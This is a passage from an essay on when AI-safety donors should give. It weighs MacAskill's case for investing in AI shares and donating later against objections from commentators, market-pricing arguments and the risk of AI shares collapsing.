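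Others gave similar reasons before the dispute and outside it. Jeff Kaufman, in a post that appeared on *EA Forum Podcast (Curated & popular)* (2026), wrote that donations now can help set up organisations to spend the coming money more effectively. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, urges individual donors to give early because the large funds will arrive slowly and unevenly, and early donors can start neglected projects that those funds would pass over. This is a good argument for a first grant of $50,000, but starting new organisations is cheap, so it doesn't show that a foundation with $10 billion should give away half of it by 2029.

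Carol N does think large sums could do good now, and points to the $20 billion that people will spend on the 2026 American elections. Wise leaders in government during an intelligence explosion could be extremely valuable. That spending shows elections can absorb money, but it doesn't show that another billion would produce wiser leaders. American law also bars charities from campaigning for candidates, so money already in a foundation or a donor-advised fund can't fund those campaigns.

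Some preparations have to start early because they require slow physical work. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, commented that researchers need time to grow plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and build pilot factories. He expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around the arrival of AGI, so these preparations would have to be ready beforehand.

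Carol N also objects that, under MacAskill's plan, a donor who waits until AI is even better and then gives it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment may be helping it take over. She would rather use AI for good while people still have some control over it. MacAskill's plan does require AI that can replace researchers and be trusted to follow instructions before the work of making it trustworthy is finished. Spending money on alignment now makes such AI more likely, and so makes later spending more valuable.

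Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #181* (2026), called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argued that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their money as quickly as possible to help it go well. He expects that by the time the investments pay off, people will be dead, will have lost control, or will be winning and have abundant money, and that in each case the moments when money mattered most will have passed. He added that investing in AI makes the problem worse by speeding up AI development.

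This ignores the period that MacAskill cares about, when the explosion has begun but its outcome is still open. A prepared foundation could spend a great deal if that period lasts two or three years, but if it lasts a few weeks, Mowshowitz is right. The 2022 model includes a version of this period, in which funders get half a year's warning before AGI. Its creators guessed that funders could spend only about 10% of their money in that time, and that this spending would achieve less than ordinary spending. To their surprise, the prospect of a warning slightly raised the best rate of spending beforehand.

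Denkenberger thought that MacAskill had said very little about risk in the podcast. Carol N answered that MacAskill cares less about extinction, relative to other things, than Mowshowitz does. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, the possible futures differ enormously in value, so steering towards the best one matters more than raising the chance of survival. A donor who agrees may see more clearly what to fund once the explosion has begun, but one who mainly wants to prevent extinction has to act before the dangerous systems exist.

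### Which premises need the market to be wrong

A donor can earn a tenfold return even if the market has priced the shares correctly. Suppose AI shares will be worth ten times as much in five years if there is an intelligence explosion, and investors put the chance of one at 5%. The shares then need only keep their value without an explosion to return 8% a year on average. A donor who agrees with the 5% expects $1,000 to become about $1,470. A donor who puts the chance at 50% expects about $5,500, but she can count on extraordinary returns only if her estimate is more accurate than the market's.

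In the comments on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, one reader thought it reasonable to expect returns of 50 to 100% a year, given how specialised AI funds had performed. AI, robotics and semiconductors are about 3% of the world's capital, and if they become the vast majority after an intelligence explosion, an investor who holds them could make about thirty times her money. The author replied that shares which have done very well for three to five years have tended to underperform the market afterwards. A donor who expects AI shares to keep beating the market needs a reason that other investors have missed.

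The thirtyfold figure also overstates what today's shareholders would receive. An industry that grows from 3% of the world's capital to most of it will probably need huge amounts of new investment. If companies raise that money by selling new shares, existing owners would own a smaller part of a much larger industry. A hundredfold return on Anthropic would make the company worth $150 trillion, about 30% of the world's assets by Jakob's estimate.

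A reader of Manifund's post objected more bluntly that if outsized returns were that easy to foresee, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to Jane Street. Manifund answered that some obvious investments, such as Nvidia and AI funds, had recently done far better than the S&P 500. The reader owned as much of these as possible, but thought it a mistake to treat their future returns as known.

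MacAskill's other premises, about AI workers and falling prices, don't require AI shares to be underpriced, but they do require an intelligence explosion, and its timing matters. The yields on inflation-linked bonds are hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction by 2036. If investors are right about that, a donor who holds back 95% of her money until the explosion will probably wait a long time while earning ordinary returns, and the usual reasons for and against patience apply. Mowshowitz's advice to spend everything quickly also depends on the market being wrong about this.

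Carol N's point about other donors is stronger, because the estimate of coming donations is based on market prices. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and its founders keep their promise, they will give away $112 billion whether or not AI transforms the economy. The argument fails if the donors break their pledges or support other causes, or if AI shares collapse.

If AI shares fell by 90%, a donor who had followed MacAskill's advice and saved in them would have a tenth of her money left just as other AI-funded giving dried up. A donor who had saved in other assets could then do far more good with each dollar than before. *Most donors get risk wrong* warns that many people with AI fortunes support only the most carefully tested charities while keeping their own wealth in a single company, and notes that shares in semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in July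 2026. Holding AI shares makes more sense for a donor who expects to need the money most if AI advances quickly, since the shares should do well then, although other donors who hold them will also be rich.
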